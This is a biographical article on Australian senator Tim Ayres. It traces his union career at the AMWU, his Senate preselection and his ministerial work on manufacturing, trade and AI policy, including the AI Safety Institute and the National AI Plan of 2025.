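# Tim Ayres: from manufacturing union leader to the Australian minister responsible for AI

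## Union official and opposition senator, 1996 to 2022

Tim Ayres has been an Australian Labor Party senator for New South Wales since July 2019. He joined cabinet as Minister for Industry and Innovation and Minister for Science on 13 May 2025, and these posts make him responsible for national policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Before entering parliament, he spent about two decades as an official of the Australian Manufacturing Workers' Union (AMWU), whose members work in factories, shipyards, food plants and maintenance workshops.

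### The Senate, the factions and the unions

In Australia's federal parliament, governments form in the House of Representatives, where each member represents one district. The Senate, the other house, reviews their bills and can reject them, and senators can serve as ministers. Each state has twelve senators on six-year terms. The Tally Room's *Incumbent Senators* lists those of New South Wales in two groups of six, with terms that expire three years apart, so an ordinary election fills six seats. Each party ranks its candidates on a ticket and wins seats in that order, in proportion to its share of the vote. A large party's first candidate is almost certain to win, and its second is usually safe. Preselection, the internal party vote that chooses the candidates, is often the harder contest.

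Labor's two main organised factions, Left and Right, commonly settle between themselves which of them fills a winnable place. The Poll Bludger (2016) noted that ordinary party members in New South Wales have a vote in Senate preselections, which members in Victoria did not have at that time. Even so, more than a year before an election, Remeikis, Karp and McGowan (2018) reported in *Kristina Keneally set for Dastyari's Senate spot* that the Right would choose the person at the top of the next New South Wales ticket, and that the seat was guaranteed.

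Unions helped to found the Labor Party in the 1890s and still affiliate to it, which gives them delegates and votes at its state conferences. Leading a union is a common route into parliament, but unions often back rival candidates. InDaily's *Calls to fix "broken" Labor after protest falls on deaf ears* (2017) described a party meeting in South Australia that filled a vacancy in the state's upper house. An Australian Workers' Union official won with 128 votes, against 22 for the state secretary of the Maritime Union, who had stood only to protest against a factional deal.

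### The AMWU

Ayres grew up on cattle farms in northern New South Wales and took a degree in industrial relations at the University of Sydney. In his first speech to the Senate, *Sen. Tim Ayres (ALP-NSW)*, Ayres (2019) said he then enrolled as a cadet in Organising Works, a training scheme of the national union federation. Parliament of Australia's *Senator the Hon Tim Ayres* lists his next posts, all in the AMWU's branch for New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory: organiser from 1996 to 2004, assistant secretary from 2004 to 2010 and secretary from 2010 to 2017. He has been a member of Labor's National Executive, which runs the party between national conferences, since April 2011.

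His early work was in the Riverina, a farming region in southern New South Wales. According to the Australian Labor Party's *Tim Ayres*, he organised metal tradesmen in country towns, workers in large factories, and food processing workers in the irrigation districts and the apple industry. In 2000 he moved back to Sydney to coordinate bargaining for maintenance and manufacturing workers in aviation and defence across the country.

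He became secretary at a bad time for the union. Ayres later told the Senate that Australian manufacturing lost a quarter of its workforce between 2012 and 2016. In his best-documented campaigns from those years, he tried to stop a closure or keep a contract in the state.

One concerned the Electrolux plant in Orange, in the central west of New South Wales, which was Australia's last refrigerator factory. In October 2013 the company's board in Sweden was deciding whether to make its next round of investment there or at its plant in Rayong, Thailand. According to the AMWU's *Orange NSW* (2013), 500 jobs at the plant and hundreds more around it were at stake, and the region could lose nearly $100 million a year. Ayres based his case for Orange on quality and skill. The factory made about 400,000 fridges and freezers a year and had a research centre with 44 expert staff. The union maintained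 that the factory was still profitable and that its products needed far fewer repairs than those from overseas plants. It asked members to write to the company's chairman.

The board decided against Orange within weeks. Ayres then said that saving the jobs should be the "number one priority" of the federal industry minister, Ian Macfarlane. SBS News' *Manufacturing has future in Aust* reported that Macfarlane expressed disappointment, promised to keep consulting industry and pointed to the government's plan to repeal the carbon tax. The plant made its last fridge on 11 April 2016. In SBS News' *'Backbone' of Orange's economy shuts down*, the plant's general manager blamed competition from labour at $2.50 an hour, while Ayres said that Electrolux had given the federal government a plan that needed very little new capital, and that the government "rejected it out of hand". Both accounts could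 be true, because a factory can cover its costs and still lose the next investment to a cheaper site. Public money might have changed that decision, but with a wage gap of that size it is unclear for how long.

The outcome at the Forgacs shipyards near Newcastle was worse for the union, because Ayres had been publicly optimistic. Forgacs built hull sections for navy destroyers, and its work was running out before the next naval orders began, a gap the industry called the "valley of death". SBS News reported that the company expected to lose more than 900 people. When the redundancies came in 2015, Ayres complained in Australian Manufacturing, a trade publication, that local MPs from the governing Liberal Party had taken up the cause only in the previous month or so. That November the engineering company Civmec moved to buy the yards, and Ayres called the deal a "sign of confidence in the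 capacity of Australian shipbuilding". Civmec completed the purchase in February 2016 and took on none of the 130 remaining workers. Ayres protested that they had learned of it only when managers called them into meetings and marched them off the job.

Cook (2016), in *Australian shipbuilding workers sacked in takeover deal*, accused the union of having known what was coming and having no intention of fighting it. Cook wrote for the World Socialist Web Site, which is hostile to the established unions as a matter of doctrine, and the article's evidence is weaker than its accusation. In December, Civmec's chief executive had said that the company would make offers to "selected staff", which was a warning of job losses but not an announcement that everyone would go. The statement does show that Ayres's confidence in November had little basis.

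In August 2016 the New South Wales government, under the Liberal premier Mike Baird, awarded a $2.3 billion contract for intercity trains to a consortium that would build them in South Korea. It passed over a European syndicate that had offered to do part of the work in the state. Ayres, in Australian Manufacturing's *AMWU*, called the decision a betrayal that exported more than 1,000 skilled jobs for a "minimal dollar saving of just 25 per cent". The transport minister, Andrew Constance, defended the contract by citing the same 25 per cent. That is a large saving on a purchase of that size, and to argue against it Ayres needed to estimate what the lost wages and apprenticeships were worth to the state, but he only gave a count of jobs. His comparison with Victoria was stronger, because its Labor government had just ordered trains with at least 60 per cent local content. "This is what a responsible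 state government looks like," he told the Illawarra Mercury. New South Wales kept to its contract. The Audit Office of New South Wales' *Rail rolling stock procurement* put the project's estimated capital cost at $2.9 billion when the government signed in 2016.

Ayres lost all three. In each, he wanted a government to use its money, as investor or customer, to keep industrial skills in the country. Future Made in Australia, the manufacturing programme he later helped run as an assistant minister, has the same premise.

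While he was union secretary, Ayres (2017) proposed in *What We Leave Behind* that Australia tax estates worth more than $5 million and give the proceeds to young people as a capital grant. Australia had mostly abolished death duties in the 1970s. Drawing on the economist Thomas Piketty, Ayres argued that wealth was accumulating among older Australians while insecure work and house prices shut the young out. He cited 2015 AMWU research which found that apprentices in the best-paid workplaces would need 11 years to save a deposit on a house in Sydney. He conceded that voters disliked inheritance taxes but thought that paying the money directly to the young might change their minds. Labor did not adopt the idea. During the 2019 campaign, the Liberals alleged that Labor was planning a death tax. Brownlee (2019), in *Labor rules out plans to introduce death taxes*, reported that Labor's leader,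 Bill Shorten, called the claim "ridiculous propaganda".

### The 2017 preselection and the 2019 election

Doug Cameron, a Labor Left senator for New South Wales and a former national secretary of the AMWU, announced in July 2016 that he would retire at the end of his term. The Left held its ballot to replace him in July 2017, nearly two years before the election. Ayres, who also came from the AMWU's leadership, beat Chris Haviland, a former federal MP, by a wide margin among the faction's delegates, but the contest was bitter. Two of the largest left-wing unions, the Maritime Union of Australia and the construction and mining union CFMEU, boycotted the vote, so his margin reflects only the delegates who took part.

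The ballot put Ayres in the second place on Labor's ticket, behind Tony Sheldon, the former national secretary of the Transport Workers' Union. The count in the Australian Electoral Commission's *New South Wales* (2019) shows how much that place was worth. To win one of the six seats a candidate needed a quota, which is the total vote divided by seven, rounded down, plus one:

$$\left\lfloor \frac{4{,}695{,}326}{7} \right\rfloor + 1 = 670{,}761$$

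Only 2,040 people gave Ayres their first preference by name. Sheldon had 1,388,011 votes, slightly more than two quotas, because his total included votes cast for the Labor ticket. His surplus above one quota moved down the ticket, and 712,175 of those votes reached Ayres, who took the fourth of the six seats on the third count. Labor lost the election nationally. The Museum of Australian Democracy's *Bill Shorten* notes that the party had led in the polls and that tax was a prominent campaign issue. Ayres entered the Senate on 1 July 2019 as an opposition senator.

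### The first speech

Ayres gave his first speech to the Senate on 30 July 2019. New senators customarily use this speech to set out their beliefs, and Ayres centred his on the claim that inequality was eroding Australian democracy.

He began with country towns. In Glen Innes, where he went to high school, the average income was 40 per cent below the national figure, and more than a third of households lived on less than $650 a week. He blamed forty years of "failed trickle-down economics, globalisation and technology", but he criticised governments more harshly, saying they had closed train lines, cut back hospitals and technical colleges and privatised services just as private employment was leaving. All the parties, including Labor, had failed these places, he said. He also said that satisfaction with democracy had collapsed within a decade, and that the poorest quarter of Australians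 were three times as likely as the richest quarter to be dissatisfied with it. He argued that people who cannot pay their bills or predict their shifts see little reason to care about parliament, and that fascist movements feed on this kind of exclusion. The figures are consistent with his argument but don't prove it, since poorer people might be less satisfied with democracy even in fairly equal countries.

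Ayres wanted a state large enough to act, funded by progressive taxes. He had just voted with his party for a package of tax cuts, although he called its third stage, for higher earners, a "fiscal time bomb". He defended the vote because the package also gave relief to cleaners and factory workers. He also wanted a higher unemployment payment, which the prime minister, Scott Morrison, had dismissed as "unfunded empathy". In a reply reported in the newspapers, Ayres condemned the "cruel, pea heart" of what he saw as a mean-spirited government.

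The other part was unions. Ayres made the usual case that they raise wages, and added that strong unions go with higher productivity and employment, referring to international evidence he didn't name. But he put more weight on unions as places where people practise self-government, and asked, "Why in Australia do democratic rights stop at the factory gate?" His example was Batlow, an apple town in his old organising territory, where women had replaced men in the cannery during the Second World War and stayed on afterwards. The AMWU's leader there, Jenny Dowell, spent decades campaigning against closure and defending permanent seasonal jobs, and Ayres said that the workers had real control over their working lives and the local economy. When he spoke about AI as minister, he returned to the question of who has a say at work.

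### Committee work

Much of an opposition senator's influence comes through committees, which can call witnesses and demand documents. Ayres served on several, mostly on foreign affairs, defence, trade and treaties, and in 2019 he sat briefly on an inquiry into future jobs in regional areas. His main post was chair of the Finance and Public Administration References Committee, which he held from 10 February 2020 to 1 June 2022. References committees investigate matters the Senate refers to them, and by convention a senator from outside the government usually chairs them.

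The inquiry into the Australian Public Service (APS), the federal civil service, best shows how he used the chair. The committee opened it after Ayres pushed for it, according to iTnews' *Senate opens probe into APS digital, data capability*. The terms of 1 December 2020, set out in Parliament of Australia's *The current capability of the Australian Public Service (APS)*, list digital and data capability first, then the results of modernisation projects since 2014 and the state of the workforce.

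The Senate Finance and Public Administration References Committee's *APS Inc* (2021), published in November 2021, made 36 recommendations. Much of it concerned the cap on average staffing levels, which limited how many public servants an agency could employ, whatever its budget. Agencies with more work than their staff could handle could still hire labour through outside firms, and many did. Labor MP Shayne Neumann's statement *VETERANS BETRAYED BY APS INC SCANDAL* (2021) cited the report's figure that labour-hire workers made up 33.4 per cent of the workforce at the Department of Veterans' Affairs in April 2021. The committee wanted the government to abolish the cap, make direct permanent employment the norm, limit labour-hire contracts for any one role to 12 months in total and publish what agencies spent on contractors and consultants. It also proposed an in-house consultancy, based on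 a British model, with the power to approve or refuse agencies' requests for outside consultants.

Its recommendations on technology followed the same reasoning. It said the government should finish and publish a stalled review of its computer systems, including those that vendors no longer supported, and then fund a long-term plan for all of them. It also said agencies should give Australian companies a fair chance at contracts and use outside providers only when "absolutely necessary", so that the public service built up its own technical skills.

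Ayres presented all this to the Senate in the language of a union official. He spoke of "sleazy Canberra deals" and, as The Canberra Times reported, called the consulting and labour-hire firms "rent seekers and ticket clippers". The Coalition senators on the committee dissented. Its Liberal deputy chair, Claire Chandler, said in Media Dragon's *Labor backs UK-style consulting hub for top bureaucrats* (2021) that many of the recommendations came straight from union submissions and ignored the agencies' evidence. Her complaint is plausible for some recommendations, such as looser limits on public-sector pay rises and stronger rights for staff to be consulted through their union. It fits the technology recommendations less well, since the long-term plan for computer systems came from an independent review of the public service in 2019.

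The committee could only make recommendations, and the Morrison government was out of office six months later. The Australian Government (2024) replied in May 2024, when Labor had been in power for two years and Ayres was an assistant minister. It gave the same answer to all 36 recommendations, saying that too much time had passed for a substantive response and that its own reforms had already dealt with many of them, without specifying which.

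## Assistant minister and promotion to cabinet, 2022 to May 2025

Labor won government in May 2022, and the new prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made Ayres an assistant minister, the lowest of three ministerial ranks. Cabinet ministers run the major departments and decide government policy together. Members of the outer ministry have their own portfolios but usually attend cabinet only when it discusses them. Assistant ministers have no vote in cabinet. They handle part of a senior minister's work, and the senior minister makes the final decisions. When Ayres was promoted three years later, there were 23 cabinet ministers, seven members of the outer ministry and 12 assistant ministers (Prime Minister of Australia, 2025).

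According to the Parliament of Australia, Ayres was Assistant Minister for Trade from 1 June 2022 to 13 May 2025. He was also Assistant Minister for Manufacturing until 29 July 2024, when he left that post to become Assistant Minister for a Future Made in Australia, a new position. He worked under Don Farrell in trade and under Ed Husic, the Minister for Industry and Science, in manufacturing.

### Trade and manufacturing

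When Ayres took the trade post, China was still restricting Australian barley, wine, coal, beef, lobster and other goods. It had begun doing so in 2020, after the Morrison government called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. Farrell, the trade minister, led the effort to remove the restrictions. He announced in *Visit to China* (2023) that he would travel to Beijing to meet the commerce minister, Wang Wentao. Ayres worked with the vice-minister Wang Shouwen, whom he met several times that year.

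One of those meetings took place in Jaipur, India, at a gathering of G20 trade ministers in August 2023. China had just dropped its duties on barley after an expedited review, with an Australian complaint pending at the World Trade Organization. In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Interview with Martin Soong, Squawk Box Asia, CNBC*, Ayres said he wanted the same approach for wine, which faced duties of about 200 per cent. He said trade would not be back to normal until every barrier had gone. In the Australian Minister for Trade's *First fields of barley make their way to China*, Farrell listed other exports that had resumed in 2023: coal, cotton, copper ores, timber logs, stone fruit and oaten hay. China lifted the wine duties in March 2024. Ayres's contribution is hard to measure, since Albanese, Farrell and the foreign minister, Penny Wong, all had higher-level talks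 with Beijing.

He also met European negotiators in Jaipur. Australia wanted to sell more beef and sugar in the European Union. Ayres called the EU's offer inadequate but would not say what tonnage would satisfy him. The talks broke down two months later.

The largest manufacturing project was the National Reconstruction Fund, a $15 billion public fund that lends to and invests in Australian industry. Ayres promoted it, but in his speeches he described it as work led by Husic. The fund did not announce its first investment until 19 November 2024, two and a half years after Labor took office.

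### Future Made in Australia

His post from July 2024 was closer to the centre of government, because he now answered to Albanese for the prime minister's own programme, Future Made in Australia. *Ayres on the social promise of Future Made in Australia*, a report in the trade publication InnovationAus, described the job as coordinating a $22.7 billion agenda spread over several portfolios, including Treasury and energy. The money was to last ten years, with about two-thirds going to three measures: a $7 billion tax credit for processing critical minerals, a $6.7 billion tax credit for making hydrogen with renewable energy, and a further $1.3 billion for early hydrogen projects.

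The legislation was before the House of Representatives when he started. The independent MP Kate Chaney supported it with reservations, telling the House that it could be Australia's answer to American clean-energy subsidies "if drafted and implemented well" (Chaney, 2024, *Future Made in Australia Bill 2024*). Parliament passed the bill before the end of the year. The act created the National Interest Framework, a test for deciding which industries deserve support. An industry can qualify if Australia could compete in it as the world cuts emissions, or if the country needs some domestic capacity for security.

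Ayres made his fullest case for the programme in *Sydney Institute* (Ayres, 2024), a speech he gave a week after taking the post. The pandemic, rivalry between the great powers and climate change had exposed how easily supply chains could fail, and he argued that waiting for a crisis before fixing such weaknesses costs more than acting early. He also argued that a country needs "sovereign capability", meaning its own factories and skilled people, to solve its own problems. Ayres later said that one Australian worker in four had a manufacturing job in the 1950s, compared with about one in 14 in 2019. In the rest of the speech, he returned to the theme of his first speech in the Senate, that people lose faith in democracy where secure jobs disappear.

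Many economists object that subsidies draw workers and capital away from firms that would use them better. Governments rarely know in advance which industries will succeed, and companies that depend on public money become skilled at lobbying for more. Pearls and Irritations' *A future made in Australia?* (2024) asked whether the programme would repeat past attempts to "pick winners at taxpayers' expense".

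Ayres acknowledged in the Sydney speech that the International Monetary Fund worried about misallocated resources. He replied that the fund had also counted more than 2,500 industrial policy measures around the world in 2023, and that the global consensus had shifted. This reply is weak because many governments can make the same mistake at once. He also said that the policy was "neither old school protectionism, nor is it dogmatic neoliberalism", and cited the National Interest Framework as a check on it. The framework requires the government to give reasons, and a tax credit pays only for goods that a company actually produces. But ministers still choose the industries, and critics distrust that choice.

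He made a better argument in a November 2024 speech, *Australian Centre for International Trade and Investment* (Ayres, 2024). He said Australia's existing strengths would not carry it through the energy transition, so it had to build new ones while other countries competed for the same investment. He repeated the chief scientist's account that Australian researchers developed solar cells in the 1980s and wifi in the 1990s, but China and the United States built the industries. These cases show that an early lead in research is not enough, but they don't show that a subsidy would have kept the factories in Australia.

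In the same speech he again criticised the New South Wales rail contracts he had fought as a union secretary, this time for their cost and quality as well as the loss of jobs. He said the imported trains had run far over budget, needed repairs on arrival and did not fit some stations and tunnels. He still gave no figure to compare with the promised saving.

### The reshuffle of May 2025

Labor won the election of 3 May 2025 by a wide margin, and its factions then divided the 30 places in the cabinet and outer ministry. Michael West Media's *Two ministers face the axe from Albanese's top team* explained that each faction and state gets a share in proportion to its seats in parliament. The prime minister then assigns the portfolios. Assistant ministers fall outside the quota, and Shepparton News noted that the prime minister chooses them.

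The Left had come out of the election slightly ahead, but Husic lost his job because of a fight within the Right. The faction's Victorian members wanted another place in the ministry, taken from its New South Wales members, who included Husic. InDaily Queensland's *Dumped Husic labels Deputy PM a 'factional assassin'* (2025) reported that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister and leader of the Victorian Right, largely drove the changes. Marles would not give way, and Husic said he then volunteered to step down to spare his New South Wales colleagues a ballot, according to The Nightly's *Husic takes aim at 'factional assassin' Deputy Prime Minister*. The attorney-general, Mark Dreyfus, lost his place to another member of the Victorian Right. The Guardian reported that Albanese chose not to protect Husic or Dreyfus.

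In a television interview quoted by SBS, Husic accused Marles of acting as a "factional assassin". He also said he had felt obliged to speak out about civilian deaths in Gaza. Doing so may have lost him friends, but the factional numbers are enough to explain his removal. There is no sign that his handling of AI played a part.

Ayres took over Husic's portfolio but not his place in the factional quota. The Victorian Right gained a place with Sam Rae and Daniel Mulino, while Ayres came in on the Left's share and went straight to cabinet, skipping the outer ministry. The Guardian's *Anthony Albanese reveals new cabinet with Tanya Plibersek named as minister* (2025) called him and Anne Aly "rising stars of the left". He was probably given industry because he had spent two years on manufacturing and most of another running Albanese's main industrial programme under Albanese's supervision, and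 because the two men come from the same faction. Press reports treated the promotion as a reward for that work. He had much less of a record in science or AI.

Industry and science bodies welcomed Ayres's appointment and made requests. In Startup Daily's *Tim Ayres is the new Industry Minister after post-election cabinet announcement*, the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering asked cabinet to treat a current review of research and development as its roadmap for innovation. The Tech Council of Australia was pleased to see the "digital economy" in the ministry, but those words were in the title of Ayres's new assistant minister. The biotechnology association AusBiotech, in BiotechDispatch's *Australia gets a new minister for industry, innovation and science*, wanted Future Made in Australia to make the life sciences an urgent priority. Start-up founders asked for AI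 investment and changes to government purchasing. According to Capital Brief's *'Most significant lever'*, the appointment may have surprised some people, including Husic.

Those founders had first noticed Ayres six months earlier. At a forum in Canberra, the Coalition's innovation spokesman, Paul Fletcher, had said that union influence made the government hostile to AI. Ayres (2024), in *National Innovation Policy Forum*, called this "arrant nonsense" and said that "Luddite-like" thinking had never been a feature of the labour movement, though he had himself told the Senate in 2019 that technology was one of the forces that had hollowed out country towns. He named PsiQuantum, which is a quantum computing company, as evidence of the government's investment in AI. The speech gave a fair idea of the minister he would be. He wanted Australian firms to adopt AI quickly, and he did not mention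 its dangers.

### The work with Andrew Charlton

Albanese appointed Andrew Charlton, an economist and Sydney MP who had founded a consulting business, to the new post of Assistant Minister for Science, Technology and the Digital Economy. He also made Charlton Cabinet Secretary, responsible for managing cabinet's business. Food & Drink Business quoted Albanese as saying that Charlton would work with Ayres on new technology, AI and their effects on jobs.

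Ayres and Charlton did not split AI into separate areas. When Riley asked about the arrangement in *Ayres on Australia's plan for economy-wide AI capability*, Ayres said that Charlton would be "engaged with all of the issues that come across my desk". Ayres had the cabinet vote and final responsibility, but Charlton had more experience of technology policy, so it is hard to tell which of them first thought of a given policy.

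### The AI agenda he inherited

Husic left behind a plan for binding rules. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) set it out in September 2024, a few weeks after Ayres had left his manufacturing post in the same department. Its starting point was that Australia's existing regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI, and that voluntary commitments were not enough in high-risk settings. It proposed ten mandatory guardrails. An organisation that developed or deployed high-risk AI would have to:

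1. publish how it assigns responsibility and complies with the rules
2. identify risks and reduce them
3. secure its systems and control the quality and origin of their data
4. test models before release and monitor them afterwards
5. make sure that people can oversee the system and step in
6. tell users when they are dealing with AI, its decisions or its content
7. give affected people a way to challenge outcomes
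8. share what other companies in the supply chain need to know to manage risks
9. keep records that outsiders can check
10. complete an assessment certifying that it complies

"Developers" meant those who design, build, train, adapt or combine AI models and applications, and "deployers" meant those who use an AI system to provide a product or service. The department wanted each duty to fall on whoever could best carry it out. For example, a company that rents access to a model usually cannot inspect its training data, so the developer would be responsible for that data.

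AI could count as high-risk because of how it was used or because it was a general-purpose model. To judge a use, organisations would weigh possible harm to people's rights, health, safety or legal position, to groups and to society, and how severe and widespread that harm might be. Software that decides whether a job applicant is suitable would qualify, but software that fills in payroll forms from timesheets probably would not. The department proposed to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models, which can serve many purposes, because nobody can foresee every use. This was hard to reconcile with its promise to leave low-risk AI largely alone, since a small and fairly weak model can also be general-purpose. However, it asked whether a threshold based on the computing power used in training would work better.

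The department left open whether the government would write the guardrails into existing laws one sector at a time, pass a framework law and amend other laws to match, or pass a single AI Act for the whole economy. *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024) counted 275 published submissions by mid-October. In March 2025 an American industry association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta complained to the Trump administration about the proposal, according to The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025). The government had not chosen an option when Ayres took over, and its National AI Plan of December 2025 did not adopt the guardrails.

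The other unfinished item came from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Campaigners said Australia had promised there to found a safety institute, a public body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks. The Journal of Cyber Policy's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* (2025) carried a statement that the participants had committed to "create or expand AI safety institutes". The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) has softer wording. In it, the leaders "support existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand such institutes, research programmes "and/or other relevant institutions". Australia could have met that with a research programme, and the text set no deadline.

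But the campaigners did not rely on the declaration alone. Australians for AI Safety's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025) said that Husic had promised an institute at the summit and that every other signatory had delivered. The second claim needs qualifying, because Germany and Italy also signed and neither is listed under its own name among the founders of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), although the European Commission is. Australia was itself a founder, which made its lack of an institute more awkward.

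The group sent its open letter to Ayres and Charlton on 14 May 2025, the day after Ayres took office. Hundreds of experts, public figures and other citizens had signed it, asking for a safety institute and an AI Act. They argued that both would help the government's productivity plans, because people who distrust AI will not use it. They cited a KPMG survey in which only a third of Australians said they trusted AI. Ayres and Charlton announced an institute that November (UTS Human Technology Institute, 2025).

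## The AI Safety Institute and the National AI Plan, May to December 2025

### "Lean in"

Ayres made his first major speech on AI, *Keynote to the AFR AI Summit*, at the Australian Financial Review's summit three weeks after joining cabinet. He said Australia had to "lean in" to AI, a phrase he repeated for months. His work on manufacturing had led him to think that a country that waits for others to build an industry ends up buying from them on their terms, so he wanted Australia to make some of its own software and AI. He was especially keen on data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. He thought they suited Australia because it had stable government, membership of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, fast-growing Asian markets nearby and the prospect of plentiful renewable power.

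He also expected AI to raise productivity, which had grown slowly for a decade, and he promised to look for ways to strengthen "worker voice and agency" as employers adopted it. He said little about risk. He said governments should regulate "where we must", but he wanted to consult his colleagues before going further. Husic was blunter at the same summit, calling the existing rules a "Swiss cheese landscape" and saying Australia should have its own AI Act, according to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine.

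In June, Ayres had not ruled that out. The Guardian's *Australia has 'no alternative' but to embrace AI* (2025) reported him saying that the government's response would include legislation and regulation, still to be decided. He was firmer about jobs. The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), the national union federation, had warned that AI put one in three workers at risk of losing their jobs. Ayres replied that new investment had historically made up for the jobs technology destroyed, and that many manufacturing workers knew it would be worse to let Australia become a technological "cul-de-sac". His argument about the total number of jobs offers little to people who lose their own, as he had seen in Orange and Newcastle.

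In *Minister Tim Ayres says job fears shouldn't hold Australia back*, Smith reported that Ayres was looking for a "pragmatic" path between AI "boosters" and "doomsayers". Ayres said that no country favoured a completely unregulated approach, and that he would study the options "before I shoot my mouth off". The treasurer, Jim Chalmers, had already said he wanted to work with Ayres and Charlton to "capitalise on the huge gains on offer, not just set guardrails".

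By September, Ayres was speaking of regulation mainly as a burden. In *Address at the National Tech Summit*, he took it for granted that the government would rule out "thickets of regulation that would discourage investment". He cited a report by Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, which had found that AI would change many occupations but eliminate few. He told the technology executives that trust took time to build and could be lost quickly, and that companies making generative AI should deal "fairly and lawfully" with copyright holders.

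Ayres's position was close to final by late October. In his *Speech to the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry's Business Leaders' Summit*, he said that Australia's laws on consumer rights, privacy, online safety and competition "apply to AI right now". He cited a Treasury review that had found consumer law broadly adequate for AI products. The review was good evidence for his claim about consumer law but had no bearing on the other three areas.

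He also turned down proposals for a new agency or taskforce to oversee AI at work, because he preferred "thoughtful conversations in each workplace". This approach suits a unionised factory, where workers have someone to bargain for them, but employees without a union have much less power to make an employer listen.

### The AI Safety Institute

Ayres and Charlton announced the AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025. *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* lists its tasks as evaluating new AI capabilities, sharing what it learns across government, publishing research, advising where laws need to change and working with its counterparts abroad. In *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*, Ayres added that it would test and monitor AI models and platforms. It would sit in his department in Canberra and start work early in 2026. He would not give a budget that day, saying he had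 learned to leave such figures to the treasurer and the finance minister, but a week later he announced that it would be $29.9 million.

The institute's powers were less clear. The ministers said it would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". In *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards*, Dudley-Nicholson took this to mean that it would stop businesses breaking the rules. The National AI Plan, published the following week, gave it the smaller job of advising existing regulators, which would go on enforcing the law. Neither the ministers' statement nor the plan gave it the power to demand access to a model, delay a release or fine a developer, so it would need the cooperation of companies that are mostly American.

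This was why Michael Noetel, a researcher at the University of Queensland, cared so much about who would lead the institute. He called it "an excellent move" in Information Age, but wanted a director with credibility in Silicon Valley who could negotiate for access. He also wanted someone focused on frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, because other parts of government already dealt with current risks and adoption. His colleague Alexander Saeri said the institute would need enough money for staff and for the large amount of computing power needed to probe such models.

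Ayres was vague about the dangers the institute would assess. In *Interview with Sabra Lane, ABC AM*, he spoke about keeping Australians safe without naming any risks. At the press conference he mentioned "some risks for our firms, for individual Australians and for communities", and in the release he referred to "malign uses". Charlton said that AI could be a force for harm "in the wrong hands". Both men were describing people who misuse a working tool. Neither mentioned the other danger that safety institutes study, which is that AI systems may behave in ways their makers did not intend.

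Lane asked what had become of Husic's mandatory guardrails. Ayres said he was "building on the work" of his predecessor, then moved on to the institute. Charlton came closer to an explanation at the press conference, when he said any rules the government made now would be out of date in six or twelve months. Ayres and Charlton also described the institute as fulfilling a commitment Australia had made in 2024, though the wording of the Seoul declaration was looser than that.

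Much of the radio interview was about two other problems in his portfolio. The first was the Tomago aluminium smelter in the Hunter Valley, which could not secure enough renewable power at a price its three owners would accept. Lane asked whether the government would spend billions supplying it with cheap electricity through Snowy Hydro, a power company. Ayres would not confirm this, but said the owners would have to invest in the plant too. He told reporters that there was "no certain outcome". The second problem was at the CSIRO, the national science agency, which was cutting research jobs. Lane put the total cut under Labor at 1,110, almost as many as the 1,150 under the conservative prime minister Tony Abbott. Ayres answered that there were "no funding cuts", that the agency still received about $1 billion a year, and that its management was reviewing its research programmes properly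 for the first time in 15 years. However, a steady budget employs fewer scientists when costs rise.

### The National AI Plan

Ayres and Charlton released the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) on 2 December. Its three goals are to capture the opportunities of AI, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. Husic had promised a narrower "capability plan" to guide investment in the AI industry, and Ayres widened it to cover adoption, work and safety.

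Most of the material on opportunity concerns data centres. Between 2023 and 2025, companies announced investments in Australian data centres that could grow to more than $100 billion. In their press release, *National AI Plan*, Ayres and Charlton credited the government with having "catalysed" this money. The total is less certain than it looks, because it appears to rest largely on one venture, Project Southgate. Its owner, Firmus, had announced a first stage of $4.5 billion and the potential to expand to $73.3 billion.

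Data centres used about 2 per cent of the power on Australia's main electricity grid in 2024, and the market operator expected their demand to triple by 2030. The government therefore promised to work with the states to write national principles for new centres. Developers would have to meet expectations on renewable energy and water-saving cooling, and in return the government would explore ways to coordinate approvals.

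The plan also lists more than $460 million for AI, mostly in research grants, but the government had already provided or committed all of it. It includes a new "AI Accelerator" round of grants for joint projects between companies and researchers, but does not state an amount. The $29.9 million for the safety institute was the main new figure.

The government relied on training and advice to spread the benefits of AI. Only 29 per cent of organisations in regional areas were adopting AI, compared with 40 per cent in the cities. The National AI Centre, an advisory body within the department, would give small businesses more help, and every federal agency would appoint a chief AI officer. The plan's passages on work reflect Ayres's influence. They call for employers to consult workers about the design of AI systems and to tell them how algorithms measure their performance. These expectations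 are not binding, and the only step towards making them so was a promise to analyse whether workplace law was keeping up.

The plan bases its approach to safety on existing law. Each regulator would deal with AI in its own field and report any gaps to the institute. The government would continue with specific measures, such as overhauling the Privacy Act and restricting "nudify" apps, which generate fake naked images of real people.

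The plan dropped the ten guardrails for high-risk AI that Husic had proposed in 2024. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released*, called this a "major reversal". When a reporter raised it at the launch, Ayres said in *Doorstop to announce the National Artificial Intelligence Plan, Sydney* that he didn't want "to play with words too much", but that the National AI Centre had issued guardrails of its own, "not mandatory guardrails". He meant its October guidance, which set out six practices for businesses, including testing, disclosure and human oversight. The guidance covered some of the same subjects as Husic's guardrails, but companies could ignore it without penalty. The plan left room for more regulation if bad actors or broader harms made it necessary.

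The plan was firmer on copyright. The government ruled out a text and data mining exception, which in some countries lets companies copy protected works to train AI without asking the owners. Ayres told reporters that the government would "in no way weaken" copyright law, and that ministers were also looking for ways for writers and artists to benefit from AI. How they would be paid remained unsettled. The Attorney-General's Department, which leads on copyright, was still consulting on other changes to the law.

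### The Lowy Institute address

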